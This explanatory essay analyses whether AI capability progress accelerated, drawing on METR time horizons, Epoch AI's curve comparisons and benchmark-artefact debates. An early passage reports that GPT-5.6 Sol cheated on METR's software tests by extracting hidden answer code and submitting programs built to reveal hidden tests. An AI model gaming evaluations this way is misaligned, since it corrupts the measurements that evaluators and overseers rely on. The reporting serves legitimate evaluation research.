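To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. If a model passed three of those five instead of two, its success rate on them would rise from 40% to 60%. At METR's usual slope, that change corresponds to a horizon about two and a half times as long. The curve METR fits also uses results on shorter tasks, which reduces the effect, but a strong model passes most of those.

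METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, but reports only that the model's time horizon is at least 16 hours, because its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

The next major model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also hard to score because it cheated. METR (2026) found that it did so more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests. Its horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts these attempts, and METR doesn't consider any of the estimates reliable. The two figures differ by about 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate in METR's table. The results for Mythos Preview and Sol therefore don't show whether the trend continued, sped up or slowed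 down in 2026.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, it compared eight ways of describing the trend, where *y* is the score and *t* is time:

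| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant on each line, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
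| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at time *t*₀ |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results, because a more flexible curve can nearly always fit known results more closely. For METR's horizon, it first fitted each curve to results up to January 2024 and measured the error on later models. It then repeated this, adding one result at a time, until the end of the data. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead.

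The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration when compared with a single straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on all three. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Neural evaluation in chess engines, by contrast, had brought a jump but no lasting increase in pace. A single straight line worked best for WeirdML.

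On this account, the claim that progress is linear needs only a small change: it is linear for each kind of model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also allows a comparison without a trend line. GPT-4.5, a large model released in February 2025 that was not trained to reason at length, scored 2.09. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, scored 2.28 at its highest setting, a lead equivalent to between four and five ECI points.

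Other curves that bend upwards also predicted well on each measure, so the test doesn't establish how fast progress is now accelerating, if at all. The researchers also knew when reasoning models had arrived before they chose the eight curves. Fitting the curves without later results doesn't remove that advantage, because a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes made within a few months of one another, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer, and the data aren't enough to separate their effects.

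### Whether the tests caused the bend

Sceptics have suggested that the tests changed at the same time as the models. From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. If these models improved enormously in those areas and only modestly elsewhere, an index that included more and more of these benchmarks would increasingly reflect the larger gains. The ECI treats all benchmarks as measures of one general capability, so a faster rise in the index could reflect either this effect or a general speed-up.

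The newer benchmarks also have higher discrimination, meaning that their scores rise more steeply with capability. In the ECI's fitted values, benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. The formula accounts for steeper slopes, but only if the slope estimates are correct. In the example with four models, the new benchmark had a slope of 2. If the penalty pulled the estimate down to 1.5 and left the difficulty at 2.5, D's score of 88% would put it at 3.8 instead of 3.5, and its lead over C would look about 20% larger than it is.

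METR's collection has a similar join. About a quarter of its tasks are single steps that take people a few seconds, and most of the rest are longer projects. The trend bends upwards at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks and begun to make progress on the long ones. Success on a long task may depend on many steps, so it responds more sharply to improvement on each step. Ability could therefore have improved at a constant rate even though the measured horizon began to grow faster at the join. This would also explain why the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls when METR counts all the short tasks as solved, since a single slope doesn't fit both kinds of task.

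Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis also suggests that METR's scale is uneven, with an unusually easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The best horizon grew from about 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, which is roughly the same range. But growth stayed fast after that, which the easy stretch alone would not explain. From o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every 100 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon is instead 5 hours, the low end of METR's range, the doubling time is about 150 days, still shorter than the long-run average of 196.

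That comparison doesn't rule out an effect from the join between short and long tasks, because the effect would be permanent. Once models reached the steeper tasks, the horizon would keep growing at the faster rate even if ability rose no faster than before.

To check its result, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways: using only record-setting models, using each company's main releases, and converting the record to daily values with or without filling in the gaps between releases. The conclusions stayed the same, so the bend doesn't come from companies releasing models more often. Epoch AI also tested whether leaving out a single result would change which curve predicted best. But both checks concern the choice of models, so they don't address the sceptics' objection to the choice of tests.

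The mathematics index is a better answer to the objection because it covers only one subject and estimates the difficulty and discrimination of each question separately. A shift from general language tests to mathematics can't have caused its bend. But most of its benchmarks are also recent, and the one from before 2024, MATH Level 5, is about 30 to 40% less steep than the others, so part of the objection remains.

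WeirdML fits both explanations. It is a single benchmark with no join between older and newer tests, so the sceptics would expect it to show no bend. Epoch AI suggests instead that its format hides the progress of reasoning models, because a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

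The artefact probably explains some but not all of the acceleration. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' slopes, so the remaining error should be smaller than if it had ignored the differences between them completely. That would have made gains on the newer benchmarks look about 1.5 to 2 times too large, similar to the 1.9-fold speed-up in the ECI. The evidence is stronger for the jump at reasoning models than for the faster pace afterwards, because the jump appears when comparing models from the same few months on many of the same tests. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it seems, because both began to rely on harder problems with many steps at about the same time.

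Researchers could better determine whether progress has sped up by testing old and new models on a fixed set of tasks that covers the whole range of difficulty and separates stronger from weaker models about equally well at every level. If the bend in the trend disappeared on these tasks, the earlier tests had caused it.

### The case for S-shaped curves

Some critics see a slowdown in the same period. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* responds to Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who had fitted exponential curves to four benchmarks. The essay points out that all four are scored as percentages, so an exponential curve will eventually predict a score above 100%. Mollick's curve for GDPval doubled every 237 days and was projected to pass 100% in April 2026, a few weeks after GPT-5.4 scored 83%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores had risen from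 about 12% to 94%, but the latest eight models all scored below his curve. The essay argues that S-shaped curves fit better and that AI progress is therefore slowing.

The criticism of the exponential curves is right, but it doesn't show that AI ability is levelling off, because a percentage score flattens near 100% even when the log-odds of success rise steadily. Critics would need to find a slowdown in a measure without such a ceiling, and neither the ECI nor the time horizon shows one so far.

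The essay's stronger argument is that some of the improvement may come from spending more on each answer. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, another of the four benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 cost $0.40 per puzzle and scored below 10%, while the leading model, GPT-5.4 at a high setting, cost $8.08, about 20 times as much. Users would still get better answers, but companies can't keep multiplying the spending per answer at that rate for long. Similarly, spending on reinforcement learning can grow very fast while it is a small part of the budget, but not once it is most of the budget. The faster pace since 2024 could therefore turn out to be the steep part of an S-curve.

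METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve to the time horizon but decided against it. The left half of such a curve looks like an exponential, so when there is no sign of slowing, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to use the curve for forecasting, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

### Why different curves fit the same few years

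The ECI's record covers roughly two years before the bend and a little over two years after it. Here are four imaginary curves over a similar period. The first is two straight lines, rising by 8 points a year and then by 15, the rates Epoch AI estimates for the ECI. The other three are a quadratic, a hyperbola and an S-curve that match the first in years 0, 2 and 4.

| Year | Two lines | Quadratic | Hyperbola | S-curve |
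|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 31 | 29 | 28 | 30 |
| 4 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 5 | 61 | 66 | 74 | 62 |
| 6 | 76 | 90 | 123 | 76 |
| 8 | 106 | 148 | 736 | 92 |

For the first four years, every curve stays within 3 points of the two lines. The ten best models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* were within about 5 ECI points of one another, so the leading company releasing its model a month earlier or later can change the record by as much as the curves differ. Four years later, the S-curve has nearly reached its ceiling of 100, the two lines have passed 100 and the hyperbola is about to become infinite.

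The curves also separate at very different times. The hyperbola is 13 points above the two lines within a year, so forecasters could soon reject it if it were wrong. The S-curve gives the same score as the two lines in year 6 and falls below them only afterwards. It may therefore take much longer to tell whether progress is levelling off than whether it is exploding.

The ECI's steady rise since the bend slightly favours the two lines. In its table, the index rose about 12 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and about 15 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Those figures could come from a constant rate with some noise or from the quadratic, which gains 13 points in the third year and 17 in the fourth. Even a single straight line was plausible until recently. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* described the whole rise in capability as linear, at a rate equivalent to about 13 ECI points a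 year. That line would have put the best model of September 2026 at about 164, close to Astra's score of 166.

An abrupt change would be easier to detect than a gradual one. Epoch AI reports that in simulated data, its method can reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Those simulations assume that the rate changes at one moment, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration may be more gradual. A doubling from 15 points a year to 30 would add less than 4 points in three months, so the change might take longer to recognise with real models.

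### Signs of a second speed-up

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and reported their findings in November 2026. According to Infobae, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9-fold, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the comparison period comes after the 2024 acceleration, so this would be a second acceleration.

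The result depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the data included three internal models more capable than any public one. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-fold speed-up Anthropic reported earlier because it includes newer unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. The public version also lacks most of the evidence METR found most useful, which Anthropic removed, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR notes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

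The public frontier shows no such doubling, since the ECI rose at about its usual pace from GPT-5 to Astra. Both findings could be correct, because the ECI record follows whichever company is ahead. Anthropic could speed up considerably without changing the record much if it started from behind or kept its best models private.

In METR's general update of the same month, Kinniment and colleagues write that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is compatible with an unchanged doubling time.

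The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all rely heavily on problems that a program can check, and Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much. For ordinary research work, OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are gains of 1.0 and 1.3 in log-odds. In the same figures, doubling task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6 on average, close to METR's usual slope. The 50% horizon on this work would therefore have doubled every three to four months, not far from METR's recent trend.

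The much slower growth that Naam found at OpenAI is in the 80% horizon, which depends more on reliability in short tasks. Both calculations cover only a few months at one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers learned what to delegate. There are no comparable figures from before 2024, so neither calculation can show whether progress on real research has accelerated.

The public index offers a clearer test. The best model of September 2027 will score about 181 if the frontier keeps rising by 15 points a year, or about 195 if the whole frontier speeds up as much as METR estimates for Anthropic.
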